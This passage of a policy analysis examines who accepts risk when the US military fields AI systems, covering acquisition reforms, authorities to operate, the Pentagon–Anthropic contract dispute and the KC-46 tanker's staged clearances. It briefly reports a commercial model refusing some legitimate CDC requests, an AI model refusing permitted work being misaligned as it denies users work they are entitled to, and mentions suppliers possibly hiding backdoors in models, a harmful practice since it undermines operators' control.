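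On the software route, where new programs no longer need an initial operational test, the fielding decision is split into many small ones. Each release may change little, and the program manager and the users may have good reason to accept it. But after ten releases, without anyone having decided to replace it, the classifier could be very different from the one a senior official approved.

### The November 2025 reform

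In November 2025, Hegseth gave portfolio acquisition executives the power to trade performance for time. They prioritize speed in decisions on cost, schedule and performance, according to Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final memo. They also set up capability trade councils, which can drop requirements and waive technical standards not in statute.

Hegseth said the Pentagon would be open to buying an "85% solution" and improving it later. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, said in Air Force Times' *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp* that portfolio executives could play a major role in deciding when to accept such a solution. He added that the department would rely on program leaders to judge how to balance speed against risks to cost and performance.

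For a weapon that uses AI, it matters a great deal which 15 per cent is missing. An interceptor with 85 per cent of its planned range defends a smaller area, a shortfall that is easy to see on a map. An interceptor that handles 85 per cent of weather conditions works perfectly in those conditions but fails in others, such as snow. One that correctly labels 85 per cent of friendly helicopters is unusable near a busy base, even if it is delivered early.

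The law firm's summary leaves it unclear whether a council could waive the military's system safety standard, which is department policy, not a statute. According to Breaking Defense's *Draft memo reveals potentially sweeping Pentagon acquisition reforms* (2025), a draft of the memo barred waivers of requirements "mandated by statute or safety." If the final text kept that exception, a portfolio executive could not drop the interceptor's identification lock, but could still let the interceptor catch a smaller share of hostile drones, because the program treats that share as a matter of performance, not safety.

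Section 1732 places a portfolio's developmental testers under the executive's authority and control. It also bars them from reporting to a second supervisor unless the secretary of the military department authorises it in writing. A tester who thinks the executive is ignoring a fault therefore has no other supervisor to turn to. The Department of War's strategy similarly makes technical warrant holders, the engineers who certify that a design meets standards, accountable to program leaders. The department expects them to help reduce the testing needed for certification.

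The Air Force has gone further by making portfolio acquisition executives the milestone decision authorities for most of their programs from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO. Exceptions include some of the largest programs and 18 special interest programs in the Air Force's *Decision Authority Delegation to PAEs* (2026). Among those 18 are the Joint Fires Network, which is command software for coordinating strikes across the services, and the Kessel Run software for running air operations. For most other Air Force programs, the same executive can now accept a serious safety risk, supervise the developmental testers and approve production.

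That executive will also have strong reasons to deliver quickly. The main measure on the planned portfolio scorecards is the time from a validated need to a working capability, according to Hastings, who summarises a version of the memo with the same title as the leaked draft. The secondary measures include the share of commercial content and how often equipment is available, but none of them counts open test deficiencies.

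The case for the reform is that someone has to make these tradeoffs. Under the old system, a specification that users no longer cared about could delay a weapon for years because no single official could drop it. Section 1732 also lets portfolio executives end development of anything with significant technical or performance deficiencies, and it requires them to get regular feedback from users.

Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, told Breaking Defense that Hegseth had put speed first without saying that he would accept higher costs and lower performance. An executive who fields a weaker interceptor is thus carrying out the policy, but may find that no superior will defend the decision after an accident. A simple remedy would be to list open risks rated serious or high on the scorecard, next to the delivery date.

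### Colonels and small drones

Hegseth had already moved many decisions about small drones much further down the chain of command. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), dated 10 July, lets commanders at the rank of colonel or Navy captain buy, test and train with drones weighing up to about 55 pounds, and grant those drones an authority to operate. These commanders cannot delegate these powers, and the drones must stay on closed networks, separate from the department's own. After testing, the first general or admiral above them may approve large purchases.

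The same memo exempted small drones, "with few exceptions", from airworthiness certification and materiel release. Airworthiness certification establishes that an aircraft is safe to fly. In a materiel release, a service confirms that equipment is safe and supportable before units receive it. Hegseth argued that small drones resemble munitions more than expensive aircraft and that the department's "major risk is risk-avoidance".

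He has a point about a two-pound quadcopter with a camera. If it crashes in a field, the unit has lost a cheap drone, and a certification process designed for crewed aircraft could take longer than the drone's useful life. The comparison with munitions is less reassuring, because munitions go through safety checks too. The memo keeps the weapons boards that review requests to arm drones, but gives them 30 days to respond. It also says battery certification should take a week.

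The memo did not change who signs for a safety risk. The rules still require the component acquisition executive to accept a high risk from a small drone. But airworthiness certification and materiel release were also when someone outside the unit would check for that signature. A colonel who buys drones from a catalogue may not know that the risk must be formally accepted.

A colonel's power over autonomous drones is narrower. The memo lets colonels test non-lethal ones in controlled environments, in coordination with the installation commander, but does not let them test lethal ones. It also did not suspend Directive 3000.09. If soldiers added software that let an armed drone choose its own targets, the drone would need senior review unless an exemption applied, even though the unit had bought it legally.

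Hegseth also called for a cycle in which units log data every day and developers retrain the drones' models every night. Software updates would reach the drones within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a quick approval by the commander. The check can establish that nobody has tampered with the new model, but not that the model still recognises a friendly helicopter, and the commander would not have time to test it on 3,000 helicopter flights before approving it. The unit could at least run regression tests overnight on a fixed set of recordings and go back to the old version if the results got worse.

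The memo does not mention the legal review of new weapons. The United States has not joined the treaty that expressly requires such reviews, but department policy has required them since 1974. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), Michael Meier of Georgetown University explains that a senior lawyer from the relevant service conducts each review at the Pentagon and must finish it before the weapon is fielded. He warns that if units buy and adapt drones themselves, new weapons may reach the battlefield without a legal review.

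Meier wants military lawyers serving with the units to conduct reviews, with help from the Pentagon's specialists. These lawyers could keep up with how quickly soldiers modify their drones, and they would know what the unit planned to attack. But they would work for the commander who wants the drone, and two units might get opposite answers about the same warhead. Meier also wants a procedure for deciding when a modification is significant enough for a new review. For AI, this procedure should also cover software changes, since a drone that has learned to attack a new type of target may need a review more than one with a slightly larger explosive charge.

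### One manager for unmanned systems

On 29 June 2026, a year after giving colonels these powers, Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which put one official in charge of nearly all drone programs. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and outranks everyone except the Secretary and the Deputy on acquisition matters in the portfolio.

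The portfolio covers drones in the three lightest of the military's five weight groups, uncrewed boats, submarines and ground vehicles, weapons to counter all of these, and the AI and swarming software that controls them. The Army's interceptor would therefore probably belong to it. The Pentagon's latest budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026).

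The manager does not control existing major acquisition programs, which stay with the services. Scanlon lists the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a jet drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray and MQ-4C Triton. The Navy also keeps its medium uncrewed surface vessel.

Within the portfolio, the manager has powers that used to belong to several people:

- The manager is the milestone decision authority, and so approves production.
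- The manager sets the safety certification standards that the portfolio's weapons must meet.
- The manager oversees operational testing and determines when a system is ready for mass production.
- The manager may halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

Hegseth or the Deputy Secretary can return the production decision on an individual program to a service or to the Pentagon's acquisition chief. The manager has no authority over the use of forces in operations, so the combatant commander still decides when to switch the interceptor on.

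The best argument for this arrangement is that it makes responsibility clear. If an interceptor hits a friendly helicopter under the older system, the program manager can blame the specification, the Army can blame the testers, and the testers can say they only gave advice. Under the new arrangement, one official approves the safety standard, the testing and the production. That official can also make the services use common standards, which matters if an Army interceptor has to recognise a Navy drone.

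*Oversight vs Insight*, an essay by former acquisition officials, supports the change as a temporary way to break old habits. But it warns that decisions will have to go further up the chain and back down, while the people who know the test data in detail will still work in the programs. "Centralizing the decision doesn't centralize the expertise," they write. The manager will see a summary of the interceptor's trials that has passed through several offices, any of which could have left out the line about snow.

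The loss of separate checks is more serious than the delay. Suppose the manager decides that the interceptor may misidentify one helicopter in 500. The manager then oversees a test designed to show that it meets this standard, and approves production when it passes. If one in 500 was a bad choice, nobody in this sequence is responsible for noticing. Under the older arrangement, a separate engineer, tester or acquisition executive might have noticed, even if each also caused delay.

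Some outside checks remain, but they are weaker for this portfolio. The test director's strongest powers cover major programs, and the portfolio includes none of the existing major programs. The director could designate other programs but is short of staff, while the new office is exempt from the department's hiring freezes and staff cuts.

The senior review of autonomous weapons also becomes less independent. Hegseth gave the manager an executive board to provide direction and recommendations. The Deputy Secretary, who can waive the senior review, chairs the board. Its members include the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for research and for acquisition, who also take part in the review. They could spend a year steering a weapon towards production and then have to judge whether it is fit to field. The under secretary for policy is the only reviewer not named to the board. Hegseth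 did not name the test director either, although the Deputy Secretary can add members.

The manager also has to coordinate with the under secretary for policy on changes to the rules on autonomy, including the overdue update of Directive 3000.09. It is reasonable to consult the manager, who has to build the weapons, but the manager also benefits from every new exemption.

One person should be responsible for the decision to field a weapon, but that person need not also set the standard and oversee the test. Hegseth could leave the manager in charge of production and let an official outside the portfolio approve the test plans and safety standards. Several people can hold the power to halt fielding, since this does not make the weapon more dangerous. If the manager and the Army's safety engineers could each hold back the interceptor, the worst result would be a delay, during which people could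 die at a base under nightly attack. But the Deputy Secretary could settle the dispute within a day and would have to sign the decision.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants to bring weapons buying and military operations even closer together. On 30 September 2026 he announced a new four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command did not yet exist in early December. Creating a combatant command of this kind requires legislation, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

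Under a memo of 30 November, the planners are to discuss the command's acquisition and service-like powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, the planners wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

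Congress would have to decide how much of the three offices' work to combine. A commander with full service-like powers could set the requirement for a drone, buy it, train the units and perhaps send them into combat. Special Operations Command already works similarly, and its users can get a fault fixed without asking another organisation. But it buys much of its equipment in small numbers for highly trained troops, while Hegseth wants the new command to supply the whole force with cheap drones.

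A commander who has to fight with a drone has a better reason than a program manager to care whether it works. But if the commander is short of drones, one with a known fault will look better than none. Congress could give the command the power to buy drones and still require an outside test agency to report on each new model before units receive it. Under the planners' fallback of delegated authority, the Secretary would decide whether to require that report.

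## Who approves AI software and general-purpose models on military networks

An authorizing official accepts a system's cybersecurity risk by granting it an authority to operate. The interceptor also needs many other approvals. For a language model that summarises intelligence or drafts orders, the authority to operate may be the only formal approval, because the Pentagon's manual on testing AI does not cover generative models and a program is unlikely to record a bad summary as a safety hazard.

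### How an authority to operate works

Suppose a division headquarters wants a language model to summarise 500 patrol reports a day. The division is imaginary, but the procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which adapts the department's usual authorization process to AI. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The system's owner rates how much harm would follow if someone stole the information, altered it or cut off access to it.
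2. The owner uses those ratings to choose controls from a government catalogue. A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting users to the data they need or logging what they do.
3. An assessor checks the controls, and technicians scan the software for known vulnerabilities.
4. The owner lists the remaining weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", with a fix and a date for each.
5. The authorizing official reads the whole package and grants the authority, grants it with conditions or refuses it.

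If a scan finds a serious flaw, the team should fix it and retest the model, since the fix may affect how the model runs. If the team can't fix the flaw before deployment, the official must either refuse approval or record why the division should run the system anyway. If the team skipped steps or lacks evidence, the official can grant only a limited authority with conditions. For example, the official might let the division use the system only to summarise unclassified reports until the contractor adds activity logs.

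Authorizing officials have a lot of discretion. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, and according to the guide, there is no standard answer to how much security evidence is enough. An official may even let an AI system run without security monitoring after documenting the reasons and obtaining an exception to policy.

The computers and software that host a model need an authority to operate, but the model does not. It gets a lighter assessment, and the results go into the host's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization, although the official can demand one and should if the risk has changed. The division could therefore replace its model with a newer one after a fairly short security check, even if the new model writes very different summaries.

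### Who signs for the answers

The Department of Defense guide states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance," although performance results should inform their decisions. Suppose testers check 200 of the division's summaries and find that six omit something important, such as a suspected roadside bomb. At that 3 per cent error rate, 15 of the division's 500 daily summaries would be bad. With only 200 checked, the true rate could be between about 1 and 6 per cent, or roughly 6 to 32 bad summaries a day. The authorizing official could still properly approve the system, because omitting a bomb from a summary is not a security breach.

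Several people could be responsible for part of the problem, but it is hard to find one who has to accept the error rate.

| Question about the summaries | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Could an intruder read or alter them? | The authorizing official |
| Do they leave out too much? | The Army, with no particular signatory |
| Could an omission cause an accident? | The official who signs for safety risks, if the program records a hazard |
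| May an officer plan a patrol from them without reading the reports? | The division commander |

The entry for the Army comes from an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction requires the department's components to verify before deployment that an AI system's performance benchmarks are sufficient, and to monitor them afterwards. This requirement is the closest thing to an approval of the model's answers. But a component is a whole military department or agency, so the Army would have to choose a person to do the verification and monitoring.

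The department's cybersecurity guide is no more specific, saying that the Pentagon's AI office and the system owners "will likely" need to set performance thresholds. NSPM-11, the President's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, or by early October. Standard methods would let the Army compare models, but someone would still have to decide whether missing three reports in a hundred is acceptable.

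The best signatory is probably the officer who runs the staff section that will use the summaries. That officer knows that leaving a bomb out of a summary matters more than misspelling a village's name. But the officer also wants to save the staff's time, so someone from another section should check a sample of the summaries every week.

### The Army's "very high risk" command software

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) shows how an authorizing official can object to software that senior leaders want. NGC2 combines battlefield data so commanders can plan and order strikes faster. In July 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, as Mike Stone of Reuters reported.

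On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the authorizing official for the Army's NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memorandum that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorized user could reach all the data, the system did not log what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. Chiulli told the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably get in and stay undetected.

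The Army's top acquisition official would have had to decide whether to accept a "high" safety risk, but the "very high" rating did not trigger that requirement because the safety standard has no such level. Under the department's process, the authorizing official could deny permission to operate or grant it with conditions. The program office could make the companies fix the faults, and commanders could keep sensitive data off the prototype in the meantime.

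The Army and the companies played the memorandum down. Anduril told Reuters (2025) that it described "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memorandum was part of a process that helped with triage, according to Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*. He also said that engineers had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, but that one application still needed work.

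These replies could all be true. Palantir's platform may have been sound, but that would not help much if other applications on the same system were insecure. Anduril and Garciga also had a fair point about timing, since security assessors are supposed to find faults in a prototype before soldiers depend on it, and the Army did not have to fix everything before letting a division try the system. But the public evidence for the fixes comes mainly from the Army and the companies, and the faults became public only because journalists obtained the memorandum.

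Work on NGC2 did not stop for long, if at all. The first exercise, in late September, tested basic functions. Zach Kramer, an Anduril executive, told Defense One that the company was not waiting to build "some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the system's common data layer, the first major award beyond the prototype, according to Breaking Defense (2026). After a large exercise in July, Army leaders called NGC2 "ready to scale" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

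The missing activity logs would have mattered even without an intruder. If software showed an officer an outdated enemy position and the officer ordered a strike on it, investigators without logs might not be able to tell what had been on the screen. Adding logs and access controls would make such a mistake easier to trace, but it wouldn't make the position more accurate, and the Army needs separate tests for accuracy.

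### The January 2026 AI strategy

Four months after Chiulli's memorandum, Hegseth put authorities to operate, testing, certification and contracting on a list of "blockers" that the department must eliminate. The Department of War (2026) published the list in its AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January. Hegseth said in a speech that the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

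Under the strategy's main deadline, the Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The department must make this a primary criterion when it buys models. A platform called GenAI.mil is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels. Another project is to develop AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

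A 30-day deadline is feasible even if network approval takes three to six months, because a host's authority to operate can cover a new model. The AI office can approve the platform once and then replace the models on it. The deadline also leaves enough time for a narrow test. If the division kept its 200 patrol reports as a standard test and an officer spent five minutes grading each new summary, grading would take about 17 hours. Testing an agent that can search files, send messages and propose targets would take far longer, because its errors can compound and nobody can list in advance everything staff will ask it to do.

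The strategy's "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for setting it up. The rules for an authority to operate are mostly department policy, so the board could probably waive a particular scan or review. It cannot waive the federal law that requires agency heads to protect their information systems.

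The strategy does not specify who accepts the risk when a test is waived. If the board drops a test of the division's model, the authorizing official can say that judging performance was not part of the job, and the division can say that the board cancelled the test. The board should have to name the official who accepts the risk and send that person a description of what was not tested.

The strategy's most disputed sentence ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word and may partly have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. If he meant the models, he decided in advance that delay is the greater risk, which officials normally judge case by case. He is probably right about a model that drafts leave forms. For an agent that helps choose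 targets, the answer depends on how often it ignores its instructions, how soon a person would notice, and what the staff would use instead, none of which an official would examine by simply citing the strategy.

### Approving code that AI wrote

The September 2026 software instruction, by contrast, adds an approval. Developers may use AI to write code, but a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers remain "fully accountable" for code they generate this way. If an AI tool rewrote the part of the interceptor's software that checks for a friendly identification code, a person would have to approve the change before it went into the program.

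The rule's value depends on who the reviewer is. As Harper describes it, the reviewer only has to be human, so the developer who asked for the change could apparently approve it. That developer is likely to check whether the code does what they asked for, but less likely to notice that they asked for the wrong thing. The Army should require a second engineer for the identification check.

The instruction also tells teams to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", put it through the same security tests as any other code, and record which models and versions they used. If someone later discovered that one of those models tends to introduce a certain flaw, an authorizing official could use the records to find the affected programs without searching all of them.

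All of this gives the authorizing official better evidence and makes a developer accountable for the code, but it doesn't replace the authority to operate. The official still accepts the risk of running the code.

### What the supplier knows and controls

An authorizing official has to rely on the supplier for much of the information about a general-purpose model, including how the developers trained it and where it tends to fail. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this relationship in unusual detail. It comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

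Anthropic supplied Claude to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department tested each new version before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. After deployment, Anthropic could not see what users asked, change the model or shut it down. It could influence military use only through the model's training and the terms it put in the contract.

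A model's training alone can cause it to refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A military headquarters could find such refusals before an operation by testing the model on realistic requests.

The contract caused the larger dispute. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". The January strategy then required officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

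### Whether a supplier may limit the risk the government accepts

Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers.

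Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic refused the new clause two days later. On 27 February Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide which military risks to take. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses, the military can't be sure it can rely on the system in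 an operation.

That uncertainty would be serious if a unit had to ask permission during a fight, for example while twenty drones were approaching a battery. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits.

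But Anthropic was right that a supplier may know about faults the buyer has missed. NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Judging it therefore takes knowledge of both the model, which the supplier knows better, and the conditions, which the military knows better. Anthropic could not establish from its own tests that Claude was too unreliable for every possible weapon, including one that attacks only warships in empty ocean. The department needed to test Claude in a specific weapon role before it could establish that Claude was reliable enough for that role.

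The department's own rules already guard against much of what worried Anthropic. If the Army wanted Claude to select targets for the hunter described earlier, the weapon would need senior review. But the Deputy Secretary can waive that review and the department can rewrite the policy, whereas changing the contract required Anthropic's agreement. That requirement was the clause's main value to Anthropic and the reason the department found it unacceptable.

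A supplier should be free to refuse to sell a model for a use it considers unsafe, and the department should be free to buy from someone else. Once the department has bought a model with no limit on that use, an official who answers to elected leaders should decide whether to use it that way. That official should have to read the supplier's evidence of failures and respond to it in writing. An "any lawful use" clause does not prevent this requirement, and the department could require suppliers to provide the evidence as a condition of every purchase.

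The department also weakened its case for fast deployment. Michael warned that a hostile supplier could hide biases or backdoors in a model, but the record contained no explanation of why the department's tests before deployment would miss them. If he was right that tests can miss deliberate sabotage, they can also miss ordinary faults, especially when the department has only 30 days. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same doubts apply to the models that replace it.

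### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11 directs agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. Companies must also be unable to make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule on changes should help whoever accepts the risk, because the supplier cannot quietly replace the version that the department tested. The rule against preventing use is harder to judge. It clearly forbids a remote off switch, but it may not forbid a written limit like Anthropic's, since the company had no technical way to enforce it. The rule also has a drawback, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault after deployment could not withdraw the model on its own. Contracts should at least require the supplier to warn the authorizing official and the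 users immediately.

The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. A company that proposes a limit once and accepts the refusal would not obviously fit that description, but the risk of losing contracts might still deter a company from proposing one.

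Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing. They must report each one in writing to two of the President's senior advisers within 30 days. These rules are stricter than those for the autonomous weapons waiver, which has no time limit. Breaking Defense noted that the exceptions could cover Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model already in use at the National Security Agency.

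### Where the courts stand

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. It also held that the company did not meet the defence procurement law's definition of a supply chain risk. But it said the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

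On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The vote was 2–1, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorized and necessary, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

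The department has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and the September ruling lets it keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

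Neither ruling prevents a supplier from refusing to sell a model for a particular use or obliges the department to accept that refusal as a contract term. The legal dispute is over how severely the department may treat a company that refuses. This also affects risk acceptance, because a supplier that expects to be excluded for raising a reliability problem may keep quiet about the next one.

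## Fielding with limits, and counting delay as a risk

An official who doubts a system can field it with limits instead of refusing it or issuing it without restriction. The services can allow equipment with known faults to be used for some purposes and withhold it from others until the faults matter less, much as an authorizing official can grant a network conditional permission to operate.

### Full, conditional and urgent release

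The Army has traditionally issued equipment under full, conditional, training and urgent materiel releases, which the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* lists among the Army's records. A training release lets soldiers learn on the equipment. The others apply to real use:

- **Full release** means that the equipment is safe, suitable for its mission and supportable, so units will have the training, spare parts and maintenance they need.
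- **Conditional release** means that the equipment falls short somewhere. The program lists each shortfall and writes a "get-well plan" with a fix and a date, and units observe stated restrictions in the meantime.
- **Urgent release** answers a commander's pressing need. The Army checks a minimum of safety and support, and the command that receives the equipment accepts much of the remaining risk.

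A conditional release might limit the interceptor to two remote outposts, require a soldier to approve every launch, and give the contractor until June to collect training images in snow. Moving the interceptor to a base beside an airport should require a new decision. In *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI*, a set of slides from the Army's weapons engineering centre, Werner (2023) states that use outside a system's intended form, fit and function would be cause for a new evaluation.

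The value of a get-well plan depends on what happens when its deadline passes. The U.S. Army's *DA PAM 700–142* (2010), an older pamphlet on conditional releases, had procedures for follow-on releases, so a program with open faults could request another. Another release is sensible if the fix is hard and the equipment is useful, but a program can also operate under temporary permissions for years.

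In July 2026 the Army replaced its release process. Portfolio acquisition executives now approve releases, and programs select the requirements that fit their equipment from a library instead of arguing for exemptions from a long checklist. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes a six-month pilot involving 26 programs, some of which served as a control group. One participant, a family of small launched drones, reached soldiers more than eight months sooner. McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, does not mention the old release types, so the Army may have kept, renamed or dropped them.

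McCallum calls the pilot a clear success, but he reports results only for workload, speed and cooperation. Six months is too short to find out whether equipment that skipped some paperwork has more faults. The new policy also gives the release decision to the official responsible for delivery, who already signs for serious safety risks.

The other services grant partial permission in different ways. The Navy issues interim flight clearances, which let an aircraft in a particular configuration fly within stated limits until an expiry date. The Air Force used "interim capability releases" for a tanker whose faults it could not fix quickly, and left the decision to the command that flies the tanker.

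### The KC-46, one mission at a time

The KC-46A tanker refuels other aircraft in flight through either a hose with a basket (a drogue) at its end or a boom, which is a rigid tube about 50 feet long. The boom's operator sits in the main cabin and steers it using a camera picture, which can be poor in some kinds of sunlight. The boom is also too stiff, so a receiving aircraft has to push harder than usual to slide it in and out.

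The Air Force accepted its first KC-46A in January 2019 with serious faults unresolved. Three years later GAO counted seven Category 1 deficiencies, which may cause death, severe injury or major damage. Nineteen months after that, the Air Force had not fully resolved any of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Update*.

In February 2021 Gen. Jacqueline Van Ovost, the head of Air Mobility Command, announced that the command would clear the tanker for operational missions in stages. She set no timetable. Her staff defined "confidence measures" for each group of missions, and she would not clear a group that fell short of them, according to the command's *AMC approves operational use of the Centerline Drogue System*. The dates in the table come from the command's *KC-46A approved to refuel 97 percent of Joint Force receivers* and *KC-46A cleared for worldwide deployments following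 first combat refuel*.

| Date | What the command cleared | Share of refuelling demand the KC-46 could then meet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2021 | Refuelling by the centre hose and drogue | Not given |
| 5 August 2021 | Boom refuelling of C-17 transports, B-52H bombers and other KC-46s | Not given |
| 13 October 2021 | F-15 and F-16 fighters | 62% |
| 6 December 2021 | C-5M transports, E-3G radar aircraft and three versions of the C-130J | Almost 70% |
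| 22 February 2022 | F-35A and F-22 fighters, and some alert missions | Nearly 85% |
| By the end of May 2022 | Carrying passengers and evacuating patients | Not given |
| 31 May 2022 | B-1B bombers, F-35B and F-35C fighters, P-8 patrol aircraft, KC-10 tankers and others | 97% |
| 14 September 2022 | Worldwide deployment | All aircraft except the A-10 |

*Air Force says KC-46 can refuel planes around the world except one* (Air Force Times, 2022) reported that the KC-46 was still not cleared to refuel the A-10 attack jet because of the tanker's stiff boom.

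The command granted all of these clearances without waiting for new cameras or a redesigned boom, because crews had flown enough refuelling missions to convince it that they could work around the faults. Brig. Gen. Ryan Samuelson, who led the command's KC-46 team, summed up the squadrons' message as "we have system deficiencies, but we got this". The first boom clearance came nine months earlier than planned.

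The workarounds took skill. Some operators guided the boom by its shadow on the receiving aircraft and relied on experience when clouds hid the sun, according to TWZ's *KC-46A’s Long-Troubled Vision System*. Others waited until the receiving aircraft had moved relative to the sun, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The repairs kept falling behind schedule. *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force once hoped to start fielding the replacement camera system in October 2025, but that the date is now in 2028. DOT&E's *KC-46A Pegasus* records that the tanker had still not completed its initial operational test by fiscal 2024. By November 2026, Boeing had delivered 116 of the 188 planned tankers, and the Air Force had just ordered the last 15.

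Boeing had strong financial reasons to hurry. Its fixed-price contract made it pay for many of the repairs, and it had lost more than $8 billion on the program by January 2026. The Air Force's one remaining limit is on its next order. It wants 75 more tankers but says it will not finalise the deal until Boeing finishes developing the cameras and resolves other problems.

### Whether the limits held

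Since the worldwide clearance, the boom's nozzle has jammed in a fighter's fuel receptacle in four accidents. They involved an F-15E in October 2022, an F-22 in November 2022, an F-15E in August 2024 and an F-22 in July 2025. In the last two, the boom struck the tanker and broke, and most of one boom fell into the Atlantic. The accidents injured nobody and caused about $33 million in damage.

The clearances do not fully explain the accidents. They governed which missions planners could assign to the KC-46, but crews had been refuelling fighters in training long before the clearances, and at least two of the accidents happened on training flights. The tankers had also made more than 40,000 refuelling contacts by May 2022, so accidents were rare. Still, the accidents show which kinds of limit worked.

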